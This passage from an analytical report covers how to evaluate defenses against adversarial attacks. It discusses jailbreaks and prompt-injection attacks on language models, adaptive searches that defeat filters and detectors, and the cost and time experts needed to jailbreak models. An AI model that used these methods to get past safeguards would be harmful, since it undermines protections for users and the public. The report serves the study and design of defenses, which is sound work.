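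Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading conference in 2018. All nine were claimed to be safe against an attacker who knew everything about them, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on blocking the gradient, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the team could not disprove the claims made for them.

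They also listed signs that a search is working badly:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker who knows less about the defense does better than one who knows more.
- Random guessing finds examples that the search misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it can change the image without limit.

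The second sign appeared in tests of one defense. Its designers attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked and left the classifier with 80% accuracy, but images made to fool a different model lowered accuracy to 67%. A stronger attack by Athalye and colleagues lowered it to 30%. A search can be poor without showing any of these signs, but if it shows one, its failure is only weak evidence that the defense works.

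Evaluators can also test the attack's search directly. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) slightly altered defended classifiers so that an adversarial example was certain to exist, then ran the original attack to see whether it would find one. If the attack often missed these examples, its failure on the real defense was only weak evidence of robustness.

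The researchers applied this test to the evaluations of 13 published defenses. Later attacks had already broken some of these defenses, and the researchers broke the rest. In 11 cases, the original attack failed the test. One of these attacks found an adversarial example only 4% of the time in the test. After the researchers fixed a mistake in its code and let it search for longer, it found one every time, and it reduced the real defense's accuracy from about 60% to 1% or less.

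A defense with a detector needs two versions of the test, because the attacker has to both fool the classifier and escape detection. The attack has to find an example that the detector misses in one version, and one that it catches in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may do well on one version by luck, but is unlikely to do well on both. For one detector, the original attack succeeded in 26% of cases on the first version and 63% on the second. An attack that took the detector into account succeeded in 99%, and reduced the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

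Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an evaluation is reliable, since two of the 13 flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack itself worked but the designers had used it incorrectly. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing usually succeeded. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the attack with random guessing.

An evaluator also has to decide when to stop searching. Tramèr and colleagues faced this decision with a defense they had expected to survive. They reduced the accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%, but couldn't get either to zero. They thought a better attack was unlikely to do much more damage, because the defense was simple and showed no sign of blocking the search. Searching for longer and from more starting points lowered accuracy by only another percentage point. This is much better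 evidence than one failed search, though they acknowledged it was not proof.

### Language-model defenses

Searching for attacks is harder on language models than on images because attackers have to choose words, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Gradient-based attacks are therefore less reliable, so their failure is even weaker evidence that the attacker's two goals conflict.

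*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something a model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates close to zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search with little computing power. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and searched for longer, most success rates rose above 90%.

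Some of these defenses were filters that checked text before or after it reached the model. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks. The filters couldn't have caught many of the successful prompt injections without also flagging far more legitimate text, because the injections looked like ordinary office instructions. The researchers still considered filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

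One defense, Data Sentinel, relied on a conflict between two of the attacker's goals, controlling the model and escaping detection. It asks a model to do a small task while ignoring the text under inspection. If the text contains an instruction strong enough to take over the model, that instruction should also disrupt the small task, which would reveal the attack.

Nasr and colleagues tested both goals together. Their attack got past the detector every time, and the model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defense, so evading the detector barely weakened the attack. The experiment used only two simple tasks, sorting spam and judging the sentiment of a text, but it is enough to disprove a claim that the goals always conflict.

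The jailbreak results are less clear about usefulness. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the attacks weren't just exploiting flaws in the scoring, but they didn't measure how accurate the jailbroken answers were. They wanted to know whether an attack was possible, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and didn't study how little would be enough.

Evaluators should test with human attackers as well as automated searches. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the more than 500 people in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Because the human result combines so many people's attempts, it doesn't mean that a typical person would beat the software. But an evaluator who used only the software would have missed weaknesses that people could find.

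Defenses that work outside the model may be better able to make the attacker's goals conflict. A program that controls which actions an agent can take could block a forbidden action even if a prompt injection persuades the model to attempt it. The conflict would then follow from the structure of the system, provided that the rules cover every harmful action and the attacker can't change them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an early result for one such defense, in which attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before they were adapted to the defense and 2.6% afterwards. This is encouraging but far from a proof, because the test was very small (n = 3) and an attack that does worse after being adapted may simply be weak.

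### How much a past failure is worth

A new defense that has survived its designers' attacks may still fail against others. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published image defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. That figure doesn't give a failure rate, because researchers may prefer to attack defenses that look weak. But it is a good reason to assume that an attack can achieve both goals unless the conflict between them has been proven or several different searches have failed to find such an attack.

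Language models can now do some of this searching. In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of AI agents together broke 87% of image defenses rewritten as exercises, but only 37% of those in researchers' original code. Many of the defenses the agents failed to break may still be weak, so a failed attack by agents doesn't replace careful testing by people.

AI agents have also begun to invent better search methods. *Claudini* describes agents that started with more than 30 existing attacks on language models and designed new ones that outperformed them. A defense that survived the best search of a year or two ago may not survive a new one, so evaluators need to repeat the tests as attacks improve. A valid proof doesn't need repeating unless the defender changes the system or the attacker finds a way to produce inputs outside the set S.

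## Telling a lasting cost from a secret

A defense may look strong only because attackers don't yet know how it works. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed this problem in the second of his six principles for military ciphers. As Petitcolas (2023) explains in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, this principle requires a system that does not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

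A cipher still has one secret, its key, and Kerckhoffs's third principle requires keys that are easy to change. An army that loses a key can issue a new one, but if its security depends on a secret design and the enemy captures it, the army has to invent another cipher and retrain everyone who uses it. Petitcolas concludes that security systems in general should keep as few secrets as possible and make them easy to replace. A defender may still choose not to publish the design, but should plan as if the attacker had it.

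### Measuring the attacker twice

A defender can apply this principle by measuring what an attack earns twice, once for an attacker who knows nothing about the defense and once for an attacker who knows how it works:

lasting cost = payoff with no defense − payoff against a known defense

value of secrecy = payoff against a known defense − payoff against an unknown defense

Suppose an attempt earns 10 on an unprotected system, 1 against an unfamiliar filter and 4 once the attacker understands the filter. The filter seems to take away 9, but 3 of that will disappear when the design gets out, leaving a lasting cost of 6.

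The informed attacker should know everything except secrets that the defender can replace easily, such as a key or the result of the next random draw. Even a good cipher fails once the enemy has the key, but that isn't a flaw in its design.

The monotone malware detectors do very well on this test, since an attacker who could only add material got nothing past them even with full knowledge of the model. The second feature that Dritsoula and colleagues added to their server monitor does badly, because most of its benefit disappeared once the attacker knew about it. The test also requires a competent attacker, since the failed image detector in the last section had survived one who had full knowledge but searched poorly.

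### How much testing an attacker needs

The two measurements don't show how hard it is for an uninformed attacker to become informed. Lowd and Meek, who also studied good-word attacks, proposed a way to measure this in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Their attacker wants to send a particular message, and each change to it has a cost. The attacker also has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit test messages to see whether the filter blocks them.

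An attacker who knew the whole filter would choose the lowest-cost version of a message that gets through. Lowd and Meek ask how many test messages an attacker without that knowledge needs to find a version that costs at most k times as much. They call a filter easy to reverse engineer if this number grows only polynomially with the number of features, for example as its square or cube, instead of doubling with every added feature. If k is close to 1, secrecy adds little to the cost of the version the attacker finds, though the attacker still has to send the test messages.

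They proved two results for linear filters, which add up weights, as both filters in their good-word study do. When the features are continuous quantities, an attacker can find an evasion whose cost is as close to the minimum as they like. When the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word appears, and every change costs the same, the attacker can always find an evasion that costs at most twice the minimum.

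The attacker can do this without working out the weights. For yes-or-no features, finding out whether a particular feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method always does it in polynomial time. Keeping the weights secret may therefore give little protection, even if the defender is right that attackers can't reconstruct the filter.

Lowd and Meek simulated 1,000 attacks on each combination of filter and word list. The table shows the median results.

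| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Changes to the message | Cost compared with the cheapest evasion | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 times | 261,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 times | 119,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 times | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 times | 10,000 |

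Even in the worst case, the attacker's message had only 1.5 times the minimum possible cost. The main obstacle was the number of test messages needed, and a provider could make this harder to overcome by limiting how many each account can send. These figures leave out attacks that never got started, about 16% of those on naive Bayes and 28% of those on maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could probably get such attacks started.

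Some filters are much harder to reverse engineer. Suppose a filter passes only two messages, and the attacker knows only the one that is useless to them. Finding the other could take an exponential number of guesses, as with a good password. A spam filter can't work like this because it has to let through all sorts of legitimate mail.

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) gives a more general reason to expect that attackers can copy a filter. The defender needed an efficient way to learn the filter from labeled examples. An attacker who collects the filter's decisions also has labeled examples. The attacker's learning problem is easier, because at least one rule of the kind being learned, the filter itself, fits those examples perfectly. With enough decisions, the same learning method can therefore produce a copy as accurate as the attacker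 wants.

However, the copy's accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, so it may still be wrong about the unusual inputs an attacker designs. In tests on the Enron emails, copying worked better against support vector machines than against naive Bayes, largely because support vector machines learn more effectively, which helps the attacker copy a filter as well as helping the defender build one.

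These results suggest that a defender should assume the informed attacker knows the filter's weights, unless there is good evidence that attackers can't get enough verdicts.

### Changing the secret before it pays off

Secrecy can still be valuable if the secret changes often enough. Lowd and Meek ended by asking whether what an attacker learns about today's filter would help tomorrow. If it wouldn't, the attacker has to study the filter again after every change.

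Suppose an attacker earns 20 a week against a filter whose settings they don't know, and 100 a week once they do. Learning the settings costs the attacker 150 in test messages and accounts, and the defender pays 30 to change them. The defender also loses an amount equal to the attacker's gross earnings. The table shows the totals over six weeks.

| Settings change | Attacker's profit from learning them each time | Attacker's profit without learning them | Defender's total cost |
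|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 450 | 120 | 600 |
| Every 3 weeks | 300 | 120 | 630 |
| Every 2 weeks | 150 | 120 | 660 |
| Every week | −300 | 120 | 270 |

If the settings never change, the attacker pays 150 in the first week and earns 100 a week from then on. Changing them every two or three weeks cuts the attacker's profit, but learning them is still profitable, so the defender pays for the changes without stopping any attacks. The attacker stops learning the settings only when they change weekly, which also cuts the defender's total cost by more than half.

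For changes every k weeks, the policy works when

cost of a change < k × (informed earnings − uninformed earnings) < cost of learning

The left side ensures that a change saves the defender more than it costs, and the right side ensures that learning the secret costs the attacker more than it gains them. With weekly changes, the three numbers are 30, 80 and 150. With changes every two weeks, the middle number rises to 160, which exceeds 150, so the policy fails. Both conditions can hold only if changing the secret costs the defender less than relearning it costs the attacker.

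If better tools cut the cost of learning to 60, the attacker would make 40 a week by relearning the settings after every weekly change, twice as much as by staying uninformed. The defender would then lose 750 over the six weeks, more than with no changes. Changing the settings every five days would only just make learning unprofitable again. Attackers can also lower the cost by sharing what they learn, since three of them splitting the original 150 would pay only 50 each.

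The new secret also has to differ enough from the old one that attackers must relearn it. A filter retrained on mostly the same mail may have similar weights, so a message disguised to pass the old version may still get through. To estimate how much work relearning takes, a defender should test the new version against an attacker who already knows the previous one. Cryptographic keys avoid this problem because knowing the old key doesn't help an attacker guess a new random one, and generating a new key takes almost no effort.

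### Drawing a filter at random

A defender can go further and choose one of two filters at random for each message. The attacker may know both filters and the odds, but not which filter will check the next message.

Vorobeychik and Li analysed this for two filters that disagree on a share D of inputs. Their attacker finds an input that one of the filters misses. If the defender draws that filter, the attack succeeds. If the defender draws the other, it succeeds with probability 1 − D. With even odds, the overall chance is

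½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − D) = 1 − D/2

In this model, the defender does best by choosing each filter with equal probability, even if one is more accurate. Otherwise, the attacker could target the filter used more often. A filter's accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't matter here, because the attacker always finds an input that the targeted filter gets wrong.

The protection is small if both filters are accurate. Two filters that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10% of them, so the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Less accurate filters could disagree more and so resist this attack better, but Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend using them for that reason.

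They also tried to make two filters differ by training them on separate sets of features. This made the attacker's copies less accurate, but the benefit faded with more training data, probably because the filters became more alike. Against indiscriminate attacks, which aren't tailored to particular inputs, the defender usually did best by always using the more accurate filter.

Randomizing between two spam filters with the same blind spot doesn't impose a lasting cost, because an attacker who can find an input that both miss will succeed every time, however often each filter is used. The cost lasts only if inputs that get past every possible draw are less useful to the attacker. Random thresholds can meet this condition. In the server example from Dritsoula and colleagues, staying below every possible threshold meant giving up much of the reward.

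Lisý and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, also found that random thresholds force a rational attacker to design less efficient attacks. When they calculated the equilibria using a network intrusion detector's error rates, random thresholds substantially lowered the detector's expected cost. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, derive an equilibrium defense that can also be seen as a classifier with a randomized threshold.

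Fresh draws have a drawback when an attacker loses little by failing. If an attack gets past one draw in ten, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. Keeping the same draw for a week would prevent this but give the attacker a week to discover it. The defender then has to compare the effort of changing the secret with the attacker's effort to relearn it, as in the six-week example.

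### Decoys that the attacker can recognize

Some defenses give the attacker false information. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim of deception as manipulating attackers' beliefs so that they make poor decisions. A common example is the honeypot, a decoy computer that looks like part of a network but is meant to attract intruders and record what they do.

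Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, modelled a network that mixes real machines with decoys. The defender can describe any machine as real or as a decoy, truthfully or not. The attacker knows the proportion of decoys but not which machines they are, and decides whether to attack each one. The payoffs are illustrative:

| What happens | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
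| Attack on a real machine | 15 | −10 |
| Attack on a decoy | −22 | 5 |
| Real machine left alone | 0 | 1 |
| Decoy left alone | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who can't tell which machines are real gains on average only if more than about 59% of them are. If half are real, the attacker would lose an average of 3.5 per attack, and so leaves the whole network alone. The defender then gets an average of 0.5 per machine.

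Now suppose the attacker has a test that catches 80% of false descriptions but also wrongly flags 50% of true ones. The defender's payoff drops from 0.5 to about −2. A simple case shows where the loss comes from. If the defender describes every machine as real, the attacker attacks the ones that the test doesn't flag, which are half of the real machines and a fifth of the decoys. The defender's average payoff is then

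0.25 × (−10) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = −1.75

An attacker with a perfect test would attack every real machine and no decoys, and the defender's payoff would be −5. The real machines would be no safer than if there were no decoys. In this model, decoys impose no lasting cost on an attacker who can recognize them.

If attackers learn which machines are decoys, the defender can restore the secret by moving the decoys, unless the attackers' test detects how decoys are built. Many decoys run as virtual machines, which simulate a computer in software, and researchers have told these apart from real hardware by timing certain instructions. Such a test would still work after a decoy was moved, so the defender would have to redesign the decoy.

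An attacker's imperfect test for decoys can also help the defender. When between about 60% and 70% of the machines are real, an attacker without a test attacks everything. An attacker with a test avoids the machines flagged as decoys, including real ones flagged by mistake. If 65% are real and the defender describes them all as real, the test raises the defender's payoff from −4.75 to about −2.6. The attacker also does better, because it avoids most of the decoys.

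A defender shouldn't rely on being in that range, since the attacker may improve the test. The deterrent also fails abruptly as the share of decoys falls. When slightly less than 59% of the machines are real, the attacker leaves everything alone, but when slightly more than 59% are real, an attacker without a test attacks everything. Near that threshold, the attacker loses almost nothing on average by attacking, so Pawlick and Zhu warn that a malicious one might accept a small loss to do the defender great harm.

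### False weak points

A defender can also mislead attackers about where a defense is weak. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this for language models in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*. In their game, the attacker wants help with one of several forbidden requests and can disguise it in many ways. The defender has a fixed budget to spread across the combinations of request and disguise, and protecting one combination does not protect the others.

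If the attacker knows where the defense is weakest, the defender has to spread the budget over every disguise. With a budget of c, where one unit fully protects one combination, and N possible disguises, the attack succeeds at equilibrium with probability

1 − (c / N) × (share of attacks that seek the most common request)

Suppose there are 20 equally common requests, 100 disguises and a budget of 10. The attack succeeds 99.5% of the time.

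Now suppose the defender can convince the attacker that a particular disguise works best for each request. The defender might do this by appearing to accept the disguised request, but giving a harmless and useless answer. The attacker then keeps using that disguise, so the defender needs to protect only one combination per request. The number of disguises no longer matters, and the attack succeeds with probability

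1 − (share of attacks that seek one of the c most common requests)

In the example, the defender can fully protect 10 of the 20 requests, and the success rate falls to 50%. Wu and colleagues prove that misleading the attacker is never worse for the defender than the original strategy, as long as the attacker believes the false signals.

If the attacker realizes that the signals are false and picks a disguise at random, the success rate in the example returns to 99.5%. An attacker who also knows which disguises are traps can avoid them and succeed every time, because the defender has left everything else unprotected. Against a fully informed attacker, the defense is therefore slightly worse than an honest one. All of its benefit comes from secrecy, including secrecy about the design, since an attacker can defeat it just by knowing that the defender uses false signals.

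Wu and colleagues also tested the idea on six language models. When they forced their automated attack to use the disguises that the defenses handled best, the share of attempts that yielded a helpful answer fell by 40% to 71%. This shows how much the defender gains when the attacker is fooled, but the experiment didn't test whether a real attacker would be.

Some of the other assumptions are also unrealistic. Training a model to resist one disguise often helps against similar ones, which would make an honest defense stronger than the formula suggests. The main model counts anything that gets past the filter as a full success for the attacker, so it leaves out the jailbreak tax. It also leaves out the harm to legitimate users. A convincing but useless answer can be worse for them than a wrongful refusal, because they may act on it without realizing it's useless.

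In a more realistic version of the model, Wu and colleagues assume that answers become less useful as the attacker combines more disguises. This limits how much disguise is worth using, even for an attacker who knows everything about the defense. The drop in usefulness would be a lasting cost, but they assume it rather than measure it, and they allow that usefulness may fall very slowly as models get better at interpreting disguised requests.

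## Deciding whether a cost is enough for the attacker at hand

Even a lasting cost deters only attackers who stand to gain less than it takes from them. In the formula V × u × p − c, an attempt is worth making when

V × u > c / p

The left side is the value of a success after any loss of usefulness. The right side is the average cost of a success, since an attacker succeeds once in every 1/p attempts and each attempt costs c.

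Suppose each attempt costs $1 and succeeds once in 1,000, so a success costs $1,000 on average. A fraudster who earns $50 per success loses an average of 95 cents per attempt and stops. Someone who values a single success at $1 million gains an average of $999 per attempt and keeps going. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Another 2,000 tries raise the chance of at least one success to about 95% and bring the total cost to $3,000. To make the attack unprofitable for this attacker, the defender would have to raise the cost of a success a thousandfold, for instance by cutting the success rate from one in a thousand to one in a million.

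A cost can also limit attackers without deterring them. Someone who values a success at $1 million but has only $100 to spend can afford 100 tries at $1 each, which give about a 10% chance of succeeding. If 1,000 such people tried, about 95 would succeed. A defender who can't tolerate even one success therefore has to consider how many people will try.

An attack that can be reused, such as a universal jailbreak, costs less per success. If the fraudster spends $1,000 finding a way in that works on 100 victims at no further cost, each success costs $10, and the attack becomes profitable after the twentieth victim.

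### Why many attacks never pay

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) uses this kind of arithmetic to explain why most internet users escape harm despite poor security. In one survey it cites, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet an estimated less than 5% of users have their accounts hijacked each year.

Their attackers want money and go after huge numbers of strangers, without knowing in advance who is vulnerable. The expected profit from one kind of attack is

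profit = (1 − s) × (sum of each user's chance of falling for it × the gain from that user) − cost of the attack

Here s is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud after the attacker gets into an account. The sum covers everyone attacked, so the attacker also pays for the attacks that fail.

Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and software can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account per million people. An account holding $100 then yields a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. If 100 criminals try this, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. Each then profits only if researching a million people costs less than $1.

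People who use their dog's name as a password are safer than such a weak password would suggest, because most other people don't do the same. Florêncio and Herley conclude that how common a weakness is matters at least as much as how bad it is. They also suggest that a bank may gain more from improving fraud detection than from helping customers avoid break-ins, because better detection reduces the return on every kind of attack at once.

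An attacker could avoid the wasted effort by picking only worthwhile targets, but *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) shows how hard this is when such targets are rare. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 has to be profitable, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. If only one person in 100,000 is, the sign has to be 5,000 times as common.

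Attackers who put effort into each victim need wealth or other value to be visible and concentrated in a few people, as Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). A company director with a public profile stands out to such attackers, and so can't rely on the protection that rarity gives the dog's owner.

That protection may also be weakening for everyone else. Herley treated attacks that require research on each victim as too laborious to run on millions of people, but language models can now do some of that research, which reduces the attacker's work per victim.

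### Rare and severe attacks

We can learn little about someone planning a single disaster from an average over millions of small frauds. Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that their model leaves out persistent attackers who want one particular target, and people motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame. Herley's later article is also about attackers who want money, and it doesn't establish which targets are most at risk from attackers with other motives.

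The harm an attack does may also be unrelated to what the attacker gains. Florêncio and Herley assume that a thief can take at most what the victim loses, and they set aside vandalism, where the victim may lose far more than the attacker gains. For a fraud, the defender can therefore use the possible loss as a rough upper limit on what the attacker would be willing to spend. A person who wants to cause mass casualties is limited only by what they can afford.

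Past experience is also less reassuring about rare attacks. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. A low rate of account theft is evidence that most account thefts aren't profitable, but ten years without a much rarer attack are weak evidence that nobody is willing to bear its cost.

### Moving to an easier target

An attacker may choose another target if the first takes too much money or effort to attack. After British banks gave their cash-machine cards better protection, criminals kept cloning the cards but withdrew the money at foreign machines that lacked that protection. Fraud in purchases made without a physical card also rose much more than forecast.

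Florêncio and Herley give a related example from card payments. Researchers had found a way to defeat the PIN check on European chip cards, but criminals had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards that didn't have this protection. The chip cards stayed safer partly because criminals had an easier target. That may satisfy the bank that issued them, but total fraud may hardly change.

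A defense can raise an attacker's costs by no more than the cost of switching to the best alternative. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. If Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is good enough for the attacker's purpose, the safeguards on the other two models add less than $300 to the cost of the attack.

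The alternative may be less capable, in which case an attacker who switches loses some capability, but this loss can be temporary. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply remove the training to refuse and turn off any filters, and the developer can't repair a weakness in copies that other people hold. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about government tests, Davies (2025) said open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

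Open-weight models are also getting closer to the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the trend holds, safeguards on a closed model will delay the spread of a given cyber capability by only a few months. The comparison didn't cover biology, where the gap could be different.

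Those months can still be useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls such a period an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the same capability for good and prepare for its misuse. In cybersecurity, for example, they could use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

### Attacker effort in a safety case

To decide whether to release a model, developers need to estimate the risk from the effort an attacker would need. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, developers argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The attacker's effort matters only in a control case, where developers accept that the model has the capability and argue that the safeguards keep the risk tolerable.

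*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical AI assistant. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each member fulfills over time and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as an unprotected model would give). This grading counts a jailbreak tax only where the red team's answers show one, consistent with Zhu and colleagues' advice not to assume one.

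Getting banned also slows an attacker down, but banning the red team would interrupt the test. Clymer and colleagues propose telling the red team's members when they would have been banned and adding a time penalty to their hours. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

The developer then estimates how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to spend, and how likely they are to succeed in that time. Time spent evading safeguards leaves less time for the rest of the project. Risk is the expected number of successes multiplied by the damage from each.

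Suppose 100 people make an attempt each year, and the safeguards force them to spend half their time on evasion. The table gives invented numbers for each person's chance of success.

| Time each person will spend | People | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10 | 5% | 20% | 12% |
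| Expected successes per year | | 0.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The unprotected assistant adds 3.3 successes a year to the 0.8 that would have happened anyway, and the protected one adds 1.0, so the safeguards remove more than two thirds of the added risk. But making evasion take longer mainly stops people who would soon have given up. The ten most patient people account for two thirds of the remaining successes, compared with about half when the assistant was unprotected.

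A universal jailbreak would move everyone from the last column towards the one before it. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example numbers and found that the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because people still needed time to finish their projects. A developer who promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. They also suggest that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

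Clymer and colleagues' argument doesn't work for harm that takes only a few days or a handful of requests, and they leave that case open. They also assume that the assistant adds to the risk only by helping novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A developer would need a separate argument about well-funded groups. Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so it may be most useful for showing which inputs matter most.

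### How long a jailbreak takes an expert

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the answers they produce are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Jailbreaking some models now takes its experts longer. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model, while developing a new jailbreak for the later one took more than seven hours.

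That is a fortyfold increase, but it comes from two models in one of the most heavily defended areas. Other requests were often much easier. Davies reports five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. It attributes resistance mostly to how much work developers put into safeguards.

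The institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse in spring 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six hours aren't directly comparable with the earlier seven because the tests covered different kinds of misuse.

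If an expert charged $200 an hour, the seven-hour jailbreak would cost about $1,400, and the 100 hours that one participant spent breaking Anthropic's exchange classifier would cost $20,000. Both are within the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues set for a novice. The novice would still have to find an expert willing to help, which may be harder than paying one. But if the expert publishes the jailbreak, others can use it for free.

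### Hours when software does the work

Hours of expert time are a useful measure of an attacker's effort only while experts do the searching, and software such as Anthropic's automated tester can now do it too. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026) describes AI attackers trained by trial and error, and jailbreaks that carried over from small open-weight models to leading ones.

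Related skills are improving quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was reporting that the length doubled every few months and that the pace had increased. Kovacs (December 2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network the institute had built. These tests measure skill at breaking into computers, not jailbreaking models, but both tasks involve long searches for a weakness.

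Software can reduce the cost of a search without reducing the time it takes, and vice versa. Suppose a search takes a person 100 hours. A hundred AI agents working in parallel might finish it in an hour, and the attacker would pay for computing instead of wages. A safety case that still assumed 100 hours of human work would overstate both the delay and the cost.

Defenders therefore need other measures as well. A price in dollars can include labor and computing, but it needs regular updating. If a search costs $10,000 today and the price halves every six months, it will fall below $1,000 in about 20 months. The number of queries and accounts an attack uses may stay useful for longer, because an AI attacker still has to send each test to the defender's system, where unusual activity can lead to a ban. This measure is weaker when jailbreaks carry over from another model, because the attacker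 can do most of the searching on that model, where the defender can't see it.

### What the cost does to everyone else

A stricter defense usually makes things harder for legitimate users as well as attackers. Suppose a filter handles a million legitimate requests a day and wrongly refuses 500 of them. A stricter setting would raise the average cost of a successful attack from $1,000 to $2,000, but it would also wrongly refuse 5,000 legitimate requests a day.

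The $50 fraudster had already stopped, and the person who values a success at $1 million will continue under either setting. The change deters only attackers who value a success at between $1,000 and $2,000. It also lowers the chance of success for attackers with small budgets, from about 10% to 5% for someone with $100. If few attackers fall into either group, the defender has inconvenienced 4,500 more people a day with little benefit.

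The other drawbacks vary widely between defenses. Monotone malware detectors miss noticeably more malware than ordinary ones when nobody is trying to evade them, while Anthropic's final filter for Claude needs little computation and rarely refuses a request. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that misuse is easier to block where the same knowledge has few harmless uses, so a strict filter may be practical in one area but not in another.

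Florêncio and Herley give a simple limit on what a defense is worth to a user:

effort < (1 − s) × chance of falling for the attack × loss

If a customer faces a 1% chance each year of a $100 fraud, and the bank stops 90% of such frauds, the customer's expected loss is 10 cents a year. Almost any precaution would cost the customer more than that.

For a severe attack, the same calculation multiplies a huge loss by a tiny probability that nobody knows well. If the loss would be $10 billion, a yearly chance of one in a million justifies spending $10,000 a year, while a chance of one in 10,000 justifies $1 million. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious estimates when the numbers are uncertain, but warn that too much caution can produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

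### Matching the defense to the attacker

The table below shows what a cost can achieve against different attackers. If an attacker fits more than one row, the defender should plan for the most demanding one. If a cost only delays an attacker, the defender needs to know how long the delay will last and have a plan for using it. Withholding a capability can mean limiting who may use a model, delaying its release or leaving certain material out of its training data. The UK AI Security Institute sees early evidence that removing harmful training data can work for open-weight models, though it's unclear how precisely developers can do this without losing useful knowledge.

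| Attacker | What imposing a cost achieves | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
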